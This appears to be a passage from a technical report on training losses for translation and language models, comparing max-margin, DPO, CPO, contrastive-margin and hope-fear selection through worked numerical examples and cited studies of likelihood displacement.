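| C | 0.40 | +0.01 | −0.21 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0.65 | +0.05 | +0.84 | +4 | +1 | +3 |
| E | −0.20 | −0.08 | −0.15 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

List ranking lowers B the most, because B is too high relative to two other candidates. It doesn't move E, because E is already last by a sufficient margin. Of the five losses, only the risk loss raises A, which has the highest true quality.

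Liu and colleagues used the word-overlap score ROUGE as the reward on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The original model gave the better of two candidate summaries a higher probability only 54.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than chance. Training raised this to 79.6 per cent, and the ROUGE-1 score of the model's own summaries rose from 44.29 to 47.78. This training combined the ranking loss, with a weight of 100, with the ordinary token-level loss. With a weight of 1,000, ROUGE-1 was only 46.83. A model trained on the ranking loss alone could no longer write summaries, although it could still rank them. The ranking loss constrains only the relative scores of complete candidates, and generation also depends on getting each next token right.

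### Learning from stored pairs

Preference losses, now common in training language models, need only a chosen output Y⁺ and a rejected one Y⁻. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) describes most of them with one formula, a function of the score difference s(Y⁺) − s(Y⁻). The max-margin loss also fits this form if we treat the top-reward candidate as chosen and its competitor as rejected, but preference losses usually train on pairs collected in advance.

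The best-known preference loss is DPO. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the goal of maximising the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model, which is normally the model as it was before this stage. The ideal model for this goal has a simple form:

p*(Y | X) = p_ref(Y | X) · exp(R(Y)/β) / Z(X)

Suppose A to E were the only possible outputs, and the reference model produced them with the probabilities in the weight column above. With β = 0.1, the ideal model would produce D 49 per cent of the time, A 45 per cent and C 5 per cent. For real text, one can't compute Z(X), the number that makes the probabilities sum to one, because it is a sum over all possible outputs. But solving the equation for the reward gives

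R(Y) = β · log(p*(Y | X) / p_ref(Y | X)) + β · log Z(X)

The last term is the same for every output to a given input, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from another. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons, uses only that difference. It sets the probability that people prefer Y⁺ to σ(R(Y⁺) − R(Y⁻)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ). Making the observed preferences as likely as possible then gives the DPO loss:

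L = −log σ(β · [log(p(Y⁺)/p_ref(Y⁺)) − log(p(Y⁻)/p_ref(Y⁻))])

Its gradient raises the log probability of the chosen output and lowers that of the rejected one with equal weight. This weight shrinks as the model separates the two outputs more. It is half its maximum at the start, when the model equals the reference. With β = 0.1, it falls below 1 per cent of the maximum once the term in square brackets reaches 50. Rafailov and colleagues report that the model can degenerate without this weighting. A hinge loss also applies a constant weight, but only until the pair reaches the margin.

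The DPO gradient never quite reaches zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the loss can keep widening the gap between the preferred and rejected candidates when the labels are nearly separable, while the related method IPO sets a finite target. Labels from a metric are an extreme case, because the metric always ranks a pair the same way and the ideal gap is therefore infinite. DPO also doesn't account for the size of the score difference. At the start of training, it would push D and A apart exactly as hard as D and E, although A is 0.05 worse than D and E is 0.85 worse.

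DPO processes two candidates instead of N, but with two models, the current one and the reference. Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*, count this as doubling both memory and computing time. (With stored pairs, one can compute the reference model's probabilities once beforehand and avoid most of this.) Their CPO loss drops the reference model and adds an ordinary likelihood term for the chosen translation:

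L = −log σ(β · [log p(Y⁺) − log p(Y⁻)]) − log p(Y⁺)

The first term is DPO with a reference model that gives all outputs the same probability. The second keeps the model close to the chosen translations. As written, the second term raises the log-probability of the chosen translation with a gradient weight of 1, while the first lowers that of the rejected one with a weight of at most β. At β = 0.1, the value Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used, CPO therefore mostly trains the model to imitate good translations and adds a mild contrast. Code that averages the likelihood term over tokens would shift the balance towards the contrast.

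Xu and colleagues introduced the three-source selection that Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues later used, but scored the translations with the average of two learned metrics. Taking the best and worst of candidates A to E would select D and E, the same two as Shu and colleagues' contrastive-margin loss. The rejected translation was often good too, and Xu and colleagues wanted the model to learn from small flaws. They trained on 22,000 sentence pairs and updated 12 million parameters, about 0.1 per cent of the model.

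A widening gap does not guarantee better output. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that minimising the DPO loss over unrestricted predictors also maximises accuracy, defined as how often the chosen output gains probability relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. Both outputs can still become less likely, as in the earlier example with the human reference. The guarantee is also loose, because when the loss is 0.01 above its minimum, the accuracy can be up to 14 percentage points below its maximum.

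Stored pairs also become stale as the model changes. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) argues that in offline training, how much an output counts in the loss no longer depends on how often the current model produces it.

### Does a max-margin loss lead to the best decision?

A substitute loss is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a fully flexible model, also leads to the decisions with the lowest expected cost. Max-margin losses often fail this test, even though they look safe. In the classical version, each output y has a score v(y), and the loss for a correct output y is

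S(v, y) = max over y′ of [cost(y′, y) + v(y′) − v(y)]

This loss is never smaller than the cost of the top-scoring output. When y′ is that output, its score is at least v(y), so the bracket is at least its cost. The bound can be far from tight, however, so lowering the loss doesn't necessarily lower the cost.

Suppose, for example, that a sentence has three possible translations. Human translators would write the first 40 per cent of the time and each of the others 30 per cent, and the penalty for any mismatch is 1. The first translation is the best choice. If all three scores are equal, the expected loss is 1. Raising the first score by 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.1 in 40 per cent of cases and raises it by 0.1 in the other 60 per cent, so the expected loss rises to 1.02. The minimum is therefore at equal scores, which don't distinguish the first translation from the others. If translators wrote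 the first translation 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 20 per cent, the same change would lower the expected loss to 0.98, so minimising the loss would favour the first translation.

The example reflects a known result that, for costs of 0 or 1, the loss is consistent only when one output has a probability of at least one half. Nowak-Vila, Rudi and Bach (2022), in *On the Consistency of Max-Margin Losses*, extend this guarantee to every cost that is a distance, meaning it is symmetric and obeys the triangle inequality. Without such a dominant output, consistency requires that for any three outputs there is a point, possibly one of the three, that lies exactly between each pair. Distances along the branches of a tree satisfy this condition, and Nowak-Vila and colleagues prove that they are sufficient for consistency. Many common costs don't satisfy it, including the 0-or-1 cost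 with more than two outputs.

Most sentences have many acceptable translations, so there is rarely one dominant output. Costs based on BLEU or BLEURT aren't distances either, since swapping the candidate and the reference can change the score. So these theorems don't guarantee that max-margin training works on such metrics, but they don't prove that it must fail. Unlike the classical loss, Shu and colleagues' loss takes the best candidate, not a human translation, as its target and picks the competitor by score alone. For one sentence with fixed rewards, it reaches zero only if the highest-reward candidate ranks first, which is the right decision. It can lead to wrong decisions when it can't reach zero on every example, for instance because two references for the same source favour different candidates. Consistency also concerns only the minimum of a loss, so it doesn't explain runs that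 become unstable before reaching it.

Several alternatives have better guarantees. The max-min-margin loss in *Consistent Structured Prediction with Max-Min Margin Markov Networks* (2020) is consistent for any cost, but each evaluation requires solving a harder optimisation problem. Probit and ramp losses are also consistent, but *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses* (2017) points out that they are not convex, so it is hard to guarantee that training finds the minimum. In *Risk Minimization in Structured Prediction using Orbit Loss*, Karmon and Keshet (2018) prove consistency for linear models with a loss whose updates are proportional to the cost of the mistake, rather than constant as with a hinge loss.

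The most recent of these, from *Linear-Core Surrogates* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026), combines advantages of hinge and logistic losses. In two-way classification, an excess hinge loss of 0.01 bounds the excess error at about 0.01, whereas the bound for the same excess logistic loss is on the order of its square root, 0.1. However, the hinge loss has a kink, which slows optimisation. Mohri and Zhong's loss is smooth and keeps the tighter bound, and they extend it to structured outputs such as sequences. Their sequence experiments involve labelling the words of a sentence, a much simpler task than translation.

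On a fixed candidate set, the risk loss avoids the problem in the three-translation example. It is linear in the rewards, so averaging it over several references is the same as averaging each candidate's reward first, and the minimum puts all the weight on the candidate with the highest average. But the risk loss isn't convex either, and the slow rise of D shows how long training can take to reach that minimum.

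## Why max-margin training becomes unstable when the best-rewarded candidate ranks low

The max-margin loss saves memory, but Shu and colleagues found training with it on BLEURT unstable. They attribute this to sentences where the model ranks the highest-reward candidate low. The loss then pushes down the model's top candidate even if its reward is nearly the best in the set, and a third candidate with a worse reward may replace it at the top.

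### Five steps on the example

In the example, D has the highest reward but only the fourth-highest model score. Suppose each update moves the two compared scores by 0.1, the margin scale c is 1, and the scores can move independently. E stays at −1.00 throughout.

| Step | Pushed down | A | B | C | D | Top candidate | Best-response reward | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | −0.48 | −0.55 | −0.62 | −0.90 | A | 0.60 | 0.47 |
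| 1 | A | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.62 | −0.80 | B | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 2 | B | −0.58 | −0.65 | −0.62 | −0.70 | A | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 3 | A | −0.68 | −0.65 | −0.62 | −0.60 | D | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| 4 | C | −0.68 | −0.65 | −0.72 | −0.50 | D | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 5 | B | −0.68 | −0.75 | −0.72 | −0.40 | D | 0.65 | 0 |

Step 1 is the failure described at the start of the report. A and D move closer together, but B, which had no term in the loss, now ranks first. In step 2, B becomes the competitor, and pushing it down returns A to the top. Step 3 puts D first, and the last two steps only widen its lead.

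The loss itself changes erratically. Step 1 raises it from 0.47 to 0.80, when it should have fallen to 0.27 because D rose and A fell by 0.1 each. It rises because D now has to lead B by 0.55, whereas before it had to lead A by only 0.05. The gradient before the step contains no information about this increase.

A's reward is only 0.05 below D's, but A still falls by the full 0.1 in step 1 because the reward gap sets the margin, not the size of the update. Changing the margin scale doesn't help. D ranks below its competitor in each of the first three steps, so the loss is positive at any scale and the steps stay the same.

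### When a third candidate takes over

Let G be the gap in model score between the model's top candidate and the top-reward candidate, and g the gap between the top candidate and some third candidate. A step of size η lowers the top candidate by η and raises the top-reward candidate by η. The third candidate then outscores both if

g < η < G − g

The best-response reward falls if the third candidate also has a lower reward than the candidate it displaces. For B, g is 0.07 and G is 0.42, so any step between 0.07 and 0.35 causes the failure.

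A suitable step size exists only if g is less than half of G, so the third candidate has to lie in the upper half of the gap. If D ranked second, no candidate would lie in the gap and a single step could not cause this damage. The lower D ranks, the more candidates lie in the gap and the wider it tends to be.

Smaller steps don't avoid the problem. With very small steps, A falls to B's level and the two then alternate in first place, because each step pushes down whichever leads. C joins them later. A ranks first without interruption for only about a quarter of the time before D takes over. If the push were proportional to the reward gap, B would fall eleven times as far per step as A, so while the two were level, B would lead in about one step in twelve instead of one in two.

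The best-rewarded candidate probably often ranks low. Shu and colleagues found almost no correlation between model score and reward among the four best beam candidates. With no correlation at all, the best-rewarded candidate in a set of ten would rank third or lower 80 per cent of the time. But a lack of correlation also weakens their explanation. If model scores are unrelated to reward, a candidate that moves into first place is as likely to be better than the one it displaces as worse, so the swaps would make the best-response reward noisy without lowering it on average. They lower it on average only if the model's top candidate is usually better than candidates with similar scores, which becomes more likely as training succeeds.

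The multi-margin loss works better here. One step raises D by 0.4 and lowers the other four by 0.1 each, which puts D at −0.50, ahead of A at −0.58. This comparison favours the multi-margin loss, because D moves four times as far as it does under max-margin. With a quarter of that step, D reaches only −0.80, but A stays first at −0.505 and the reward doesn't drop.

This holds generally as long as the scores can move independently. A multi-margin step lowers the score of every candidate that D doesn't yet beat by the required margin. It lowers them all by the same amount, so their order stays the same. The remaining candidates already rank below D, so either the previous leader or D ranks first after the step.

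### Whether the damage lasts

The example recovered within three steps, and any fixed candidate set with independent scores will recover too. D rises at every step and no other candidate does, so D must eventually lead. It needs to climb at most 0.42, which takes no more than five steps of 0.1. Lasting harm can therefore occur only if the candidate set changes or the scores are not independent.

The instability may arise because training ends too soon. Shu and colleagues' runs typically converged within one or two passes over the data. In the example, B ranks first after one visit to the sentence, A after two, and D only after three. Edunov and colleagues, who reported no instability with max-margin training, ran their sequence-level losses for 10 to 20 passes. This fits the explanation, but their reward and loss also differed, so the number of passes may not be what mattered.

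Real candidates also share parameters, so changing one score affects the others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an extreme case. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0, and the model has a single parameter θ, which makes their probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^−θ and 1. Favouring the first response over the third requires raising θ, which makes the second response, the best one, less likely. With 50 comparisons between the first and third responses and 5 for each other pair, DPO ended with probabilities of 0.47, 0.21 and 0.32. The average reward was 0.895, whereas equal probabilities would have given 1. More training would not help, because the loss was already at its minimum. With 10 comparisons per pair, the best response ranked first and the average reward rose to 1.17.

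A large network has far more freedom than this, but the probabilities it assigns to different outputs still don't change independently. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), a single update on one pair also raised the probability of responses similar in meaning to the preferred one, while unrelated responses were barely affected.

The candidates and their rewards can also make training unstable. A new beam search may drop D or add a better-scoring candidate, which wastes the earlier pushes on D. The choice of D may also be mostly noise, since D's reward beats A's by 0.05, about a tenth of the standard deviation that Shu and colleagues measured for BLEURT scores. If the metric's errors decide which of two good candidates counts as the best, the loss pushes the other one down without justification.

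The mechanism is arithmetically sound, but nobody has shown that it caused the instability in Shu and colleagues' runs. They mention the instability in one sentence and show no max-margin training curve. All their curves come from the contrastive-margin loss, which pushes down the lowest-reward candidate instead. They also don't count how often a third candidate took over the top rank. Even with the contrastive-margin loss, training was less steady on BLEU than on BLEURT, so stability depends on the reward as well as the loss.

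### When the third output lies outside the set

The output that becomes most probable may be outside the candidate set. A margin loss constrains only the difference between two candidates' scores, so both candidates can become less probable while that difference grows. The best evidence for this comes from DPO, which also trains on the difference between two outputs' scores.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. The DPO loss is lowest when the first two answers are equally probable. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 achieve this, but so do 0.0005, 0.0005 and 0.999. The third answer never appears in the data, so the loss does not limit its probability.

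*Preference learning made easy* describes a model that produces only two answers, a good one and a slightly worse one. A new model can improve the DPO objective by making the good answer more likely relative to the slightly worse one, while giving most of the probability to a third, much worse answer. This can happen even without contradictory labels, with training pairs from the model itself and unlimited data.

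Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues also trained a small recurrent network on a single pair of sequences, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, whose hinge loss closely resembles the max-margin loss. The probability of the sequences in the pair fell during training, and some sequences outside the data gained a substantial share.

### Likelihood displacement in language models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where the preferred outputs become less probable even though the preference loss falls. They regard it as benign if the outputs that become more probable are about as good, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

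In their simplest test, they trained a model with DPO on a single prompt with one-word answers. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Trained to prefer | Probability of the preferred word | Notable gains among words with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
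| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

When the two words had opposite meanings, the probability went mostly to other spellings of the preferred word. When they had similar meanings, some of it went to words that mean the opposite.

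Razin and colleagues explain this using the vectors with which the model scores each word. Training raises the scores of other words roughly in proportion to how well their vectors align with the preferred word's vector minus the rejected word's. Suppose, with invented coordinates, that the preferred word No is (−1, 1) and the rejected word Never is (−1.2, −1), where the first number stands for agreement. The difference is (0.2, 2), because the negative meaning the two words share almost cancels out. If Yes is (1, 1), its dot product with the difference is 2.2, so its score rises strongly.

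Razin and colleagues saw the same problem in a realistic setting when they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers that each model had generated. For over 70 per cent of the prompts, both answers were refusals. Even though the training aimed only to increase refusals, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT. As in the max-margin example, the loss pushed down an output that was nearly as good as the preferred one, and a worse one took its place.

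Later work finds falling likelihoods in other settings. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that both chosen and rejected answers became much less likely on test data as well as training data. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), a significant portion of 92,900 chosen summaries had become much less likely after one pass of training Llama-3-8B-Instruct. According to *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026), much of the fall comes from a few outlier tokens, so an average over whole answers can hide where it occurs.

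Falling likelihoods are not always harmful. Before DPO, developers often train the model on the preferred answers. This makes those answers unusually probable, so almost any later change to the model lowers their likelihood. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found that as the likelihood of preferred summaries fell, the win rate judged by GPT-4 first rose and only later declined. The risk is greater in tasks with few correct answers. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at maths and reasoning. Translation probably falls between these cases, since a sentence has many acceptable translations but far more bad ones.

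### Why two outputs move together

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, work out when a margin loss moves both outputs in the same direction. Let g₊ be the gradient of the chosen output's log probability and g₋ that of the rejected one's. A small DPO update changes the two log probabilities by approximately

chosen: C · (‖g₊‖² − ⟨g₊, g₋⟩)

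rejected: C · (⟨g₊, g₋⟩ − ‖g₋‖²)

where C is a positive number and ⟨g₊, g₋⟩ is the inner product, which is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. The difference between the two changes is never negative, so the margin grows or stays the same. But each output's change also depends on the other's gradient, which Yuan and colleagues call gradient entanglement. The numbers below are invented and leave out the factor C.

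| ‖g₊‖² | ‖g₋‖² | Inner product | Change in chosen | Change in rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | +2 | −7 |
| 4 | 9 | 5 | −1 | −4 |
| 9 | 4 | 5 | +4 | +1 |

In the second row both outputs become less likely, and in the third both become more likely. Yuan and colleagues often observed both becoming less likely, because the rejected output's gradient tended to be longer. Under the same approximation, the log probability of any other output changes by C times the difference between its gradient's inner products with g₊ and with g₋. A third translation therefore becomes more likely if its gradient overlaps more with g₊ than with g₋, regardless of its quality.

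The inner product tends to be large when the two outputs share many words. For example, the chosen translation might be "the committee approved the budget on Friday", and the other might have "rejected" in place of "approved". The update raises the probability of "the budget on Friday" after "approved" and lowers it after "rejected". If the model was more confident of these words after "approved", the downward push is stronger, because a token's gradient is larger when its probability is lower. The two contexts are so similar that the words then become less likely after "approved" too. Yuan and colleagues prove a version of this for two outputs that differ in a single token. In the chosen output, that token becomes more likely, the tokens before it stay the same, and the tokens after it become less likely. If the shared ending is long, these decreases can outweigh the gain.

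Yuan and colleagues tested this by training GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets. The chosen answer became more likely when it was just "Positive" or "Negative". It became less likely when the word "sentiment" followed, and its probability fell further with the ending "sentiment based on my judgement". The first result seems to conflict with the one-word tests of Razin and colleagues. Some of the difference may arise because Yuan and colleagues' proof for single tokens keeps the network's internal representation of the prompt fixed, while Razin and colleagues' analysis lets it change.

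The two teams also disagree about which pairs are dangerous. Razin and colleagues found that the number of differing words did not predict displacement. Their own measure, the CHES score, did. It adds up the network's internal vectors over each answer, giving h₊ and h₋, and computes

CHES = ⟨h₊, h₋⟩ − ‖h₊‖²

This has the same form as Yuan and colleagues' condition for the chosen output's probability to fall, with internal vectors in place of gradients. Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 pairs, chosen by their CHES scores. The probability of the preferred answers fell more in groups with higher scores, and it rose in the group with the lowest scores. The fall therefore probably depends on how similarly the network represents the two outputs, and shared wording is only a rough guide to that.

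Beam-search candidates are often near-copies of each other, so entanglement should be strong in translation. But probabilities may not fall as they did under DPO, because the max-margin loss pushes down the model's most probable candidate and pushes up a less probable one, which would usually have the longer gradient. This is the case in the third row of the table, where both probabilities rise. Neither team tested max-margin training on translation candidates.

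An extra loss term that directly raises the likelihood of the chosen output can counteract the fall. In Yuan and colleagues' summarisation tests, the chosen answers consistently became more likely under all four losses with such a term, including CPO and SLiC. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) also found that the decline was largely suppressed when DPO training included a similar term.

### Where the lost probability goes

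In the max-margin example, B, the next most probable candidate, took first place. Outputs outside the candidate set may gain probability in a similar way. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that when the preferred output loses probability, most of the lost probability goes to the most probable remaining output.

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named a related problem the "squeezing effect" in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. If a model gives four tokens probabilities of 80, 14.9, 5 and 0.1 per cent, and an update pushes down only the last one, the gradient raises the raw score of each other token in proportion to its probability, so the most likely token gains most. After a step of size 1, the probabilities are about 89, 8.6, 2.6 and 0.02 per cent. The 5 per cent token has lost about half its probability, although the rejected token started with only 0.1 per cent. If the 5 per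 cent token was the preferred one and the loss also raises it in the same position, the upward push cancels this side effect on the other tokens. In longer outputs the two pushes act in different contexts and need not cancel.

*Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats negative updates as harmful mainly when the rejected output is already very improbable. Lowering its probability further teaches the model little about the preference but may greatly change the probabilities of other outputs. The margin still grows, so a chart of it would not show the problem.

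The same problem occurs in a milder form when training on larger groups. GRPO, which compares sampled answers with their group's average, is closer to candidate-set training than DPO is. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) found that correct answers often gained very little probability or even lost some, and named this "lazy likelihood displacement". In an experiment in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), ignoring the wrong answers led to larger gains for the correct ones on most questions. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) reports that the problem is worse with wrong answers to which the model assigns low probability or wrong answers that resemble correct ones.

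A smaller group also concentrates the downward push on fewer wrong outputs. *ANCORA* (2026) compares the GRPO update on a small sample with an ideal update on all possible outputs, only one of which is correct. If there are 1,000 outputs, the ideal update gives each wrong one a weight of 1/1,000. A sample of ten that includes the correct output gives each of its nine wrong ones a weight of 1/10, a hundred times as much. The model then learns to avoid those nine instead of wrong outputs in general. The max-margin loss puts the whole downward push on one candidate, usually a fairly good one.

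### How often training corrects a wrong ranking

Max-margin training can reorder candidates too readily, whereas DPO tends to reorder them too little. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) measured ranking accuracy. This is the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. Most preference-trained models they tested scored below 60 per cent on common datasets. On one of these, AlpacaFarm, four 7-billion-parameter models scored 40 to 42 per cent, or 53 to 54 per cent with length-normalised probabilities.

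They then trained three models with DPO and tracked individual pairs. When the validation loss reached its minimum, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs the original model had ranked wrongly. The loss fell mostly because the models widened the gap in pairs that were already in the right order.

This happens because DPO measures progress relative to the reference model. Let c be the reference model's log probability for the rejected output minus its log probability for the preferred one. Chen and colleagues prove that the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss on it is at or below −log σ(βc). Suppose A and D each have ten tokens, and the reference model's average log probability per token is 0.42 higher for A, so c is 4.2. With β = 0.1, the loss starts at 0.69 and has to fall to 0.50 before D overtakes A. With 50 tokens each and the same gap per token,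 c would be 21 and the loss would have to fall to 0.12. Chen and colleagues found that the hard pairs were substantially longer.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* that, for large β, DPO acts like a hinge loss whose required margin is the reference model's own gap, −c. In the ten-token example the margin is −4.2, so the hinge loss falls to zero as soon as D trails A by less than it did originally. They add a term that makes the required margin positive. This raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, from 28.9 per cent with DPO to 32.6 per cent. The 90 per cent confidence intervals are close but don't overlap.

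Keeping the original order isn't always a mistake. The objective behind DPO trades reward against distance from the reference model. With β = 0.1, the reward gap of 0.05 between D and A raises D's log probability relative to A's by only 0.5, so even the ideal model would leave D 3.7 behind A. This is helpful in the example because the metric overrates D. But the trade-off explains only part of what Chen and colleagues found. They calculated that, with perfect training, each of the four models would have had a median ranking accuracy between 93 and 99 per cent across a range of β values, without length normalisation.

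Chen and colleagues take this as a reason to use stronger reference models and fresh training pairs, whereas *FocalPO* (2025) concentrates training on the pairs the model already ranks correctly. New losses have had mixed results. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* cites a 2026 comparison in which none of 20 DPO variants outperformed plain DPO after correction for multiple testing.

Better ranking doesn't guarantee better output. When Chen and colleagues tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter model during DPO training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together at first. As the model moved further from its starting point, ranking accuracy and test loss kept improving, but the win rate fell.

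## Choosing which candidates to raise and which to lower

The max-margin loss failed on the example because it pushed down A, a good translation, and B took its place. A pairwise loss always raises one candidate and lowers another, so choosing a different pair may avoid this failure without any other change to the loss.

### The best against the worst

Shu and colleagues still raise the top-reward candidate, Y*, but they lower the candidate with the worst reward, Y⁻, whatever its model score. They call this the contrastive-margin loss:

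L = max(0, m − s(Y*) + s(Y⁻)), with m = c · (R(Y*) − R(Y⁻))

If the set has only two candidates, this loss is the same as the max-margin loss, since the only competitor is also the worst. In the example, it raises D and lowers E. With c = 1, D has to lead E by 0.85 but leads by 0.10, so the loss starts at 0.75. The steps are 0.1 each, as before.

| Step | D | E | Top candidate | Best-response reward | Loss |
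|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.90 | −1.00 | A | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 1 | −0.80 | −1.10 | A | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| 2 | −0.70 | −1.20 | A | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.60 | −1.30 | A | 0.60 | 0.15 |
| 4 | −0.50 | −1.40 | A | 0.60 | 0 |

The loss falls steadily, and no bad translation reaches the top. But the loss is zero after four steps, so training on this sentence stops just before D would have overtaken A. A still ranks first, at −0.48 against D's −0.50.

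Shu and colleagues call lowering the worst candidate "a much safer choice" than lowering the candidate the model scores highest. If the set is fixed and scores can move independently, a step that raises the highest-reward candidate and lowers the worst never reduces the reward of the model's top-scored candidate. The top-scored candidate changes only when the highest-reward candidate overtakes it, or when it is the worst candidate and falls, in which case any replacement has a higher reward.

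The loss may not raise the reward either, because it has no term for A, B or C. Shu and colleagues acknowledge that it does not explicitly optimise the best-response reward, although that reward rose in their experiments. If model score and reward were unrelated, the model's top candidate in a set of ten would be neither the best nor the worst by reward 80 per cent of the time. In those cases, the user would see the same sentence after the update unless the top-reward candidate's score rose above that sentence's.

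Whether D gets that far depends on the margin. With c = 1.1, D must lead E by 0.935, which takes a fifth step and puts D first at −0.40. Shu and colleagues tuned the margin on validation data and chose 0.1 for BLEURT and 0.3 for a smoothed version of BLEU. In the example, a required lead of 0.1 would mean no training, because D already leads E by that much. This comparison is only illustrative, because Shu and colleagues' scores are raw network outputs on a different scale. With max-margin, by contrast, the margin scale made no difference until D reached the top.

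### Hope and fear

Researchers faced the same choice before neural translation. Statistical translation systems scored a candidate as a weighted sum of features, such as its probability under a language model, and developers tuned the weights on a few thousand sentences. The standard tuning method, minimum error rate training (MERT), searches directly for the weights whose top outputs get the best BLEU score. It doesn't need a substitute loss, but it is reliable for only a few dozen weights. Developers of systems with thousands of weights needed such a loss, so they had to choose one candidate to raise and one to lower.

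Chiang (2012), in *Hope and Fear for Discriminative Training of Statistical Translation Models*, uses the model score to choose both candidates:

hope = the candidate with the highest s(Y) + R(Y)

fear = the candidate with the highest s(Y) − R(Y)

The update raises the hope candidate, a good translation that the model could easily produce, and lowers the fear candidate, a bad one that it might well produce. The names come from Kevin Knight.

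| Candidate | Model score | Reward | Score plus reward | Score minus reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.48 | 0.60 | **0.12** | −1.08 |
| B | −0.55 | 0.10 | −0.45 | **−0.65** |
| C | −0.62 | 0.40 | −0.22 | −1.02 |
| D | −0.90 | 0.65 | −0.25 | −1.55 |
| E | −1.00 | −0.20 | −1.20 | −0.80 |

Here A is the hope candidate and B is the fear candidate. E is a worse translation than B, but it is not the fear candidate because the model is much less likely to output it. Two steps of 0.1 raise A to −0.28 and lower B to −0.75. E then becomes the fear candidate, and a third step raises A to −0.18 and lowers E to −1.10. A now has the highest value in both columns, so it is both the hope and the fear candidate, and the update is zero.

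D is neither raised nor lowered. Training has missed a gain of 0.05 in proxy reward, but the outcome is right in terms of true quality, because A is the best translation and now has a comfortable lead.

Max-margin training was risky because it lowered a high-scoring candidate. The fear formula also allows this, but it limits how much reward can be lost. Suppose the fear candidate ranks first and a third candidate's model score is lower by g. Because the fear candidate has the highest s − R, the third candidate's reward can be at most g lower. The third candidate can only move into first place if g is smaller than the step. With independent scores, a step of 0.1 therefore lowers best-response reward by less than 0.1, whereas the first max-margin step lowered it by 0.50.

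Chiang had a different reason for preferring hope candidates to those with the highest reward. Statistical systems translated by applying rules that each turned a few source words into a few target words. Different rules can produce the same sentence, and some may be wrong. For example, one Arabic sentence has the reference translation "A pretzel, a salted biscuit, became lodged in his throat", but the Arabic is closer to "a piece of a salted biscuit, a 'pretzel', blocked his throat". A system might match the reference by using a bad rule that translates the words for "blocked a piece of" as "a pretzel". An update towards that output would strengthen the rule and make translations of other sentences worse. The literal translation is a better target because sensible rules produce it.

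A neural model has no separate rules, so this argument applies only by analogy. Raising the probability of a very improbable sentence may still require larger changes to parameters that other sentences share. Its high reward may also be a mistake, as it is for D.

A common shortcut was to target the highest-BLEU candidate among the n that the model scored highest. A short list excludes improbable candidates, but a longer one lets more of them in, which can make the target worse. The same should apply to the top-reward candidate in a contrastive-margin loss. Hope selection doesn't have this problem, and Chiang expected it to benefit from longer lists.

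Chiang also varied the weight on the reward in the hope formula from 0.2 to 5. Heavier weights gave faster early progress, while lighter weights gave better final BLEU. The exception was 0.2, which may have needed more training. A weight of 1 was a good compromise. In the example, D would become the hope candidate only at a weight above 8.4.

This is the paper's best evidence for hope candidates, because the main result has other causes. Chiang's best Arabic–English system scored 47.6 BLEU, against 45.2 for MERT, but it also had thousands of extra features and a better training algorithm. With the small feature set, hope–fear training scored 44.9, close to minimum risk training at 44.8 and slightly below MERT.

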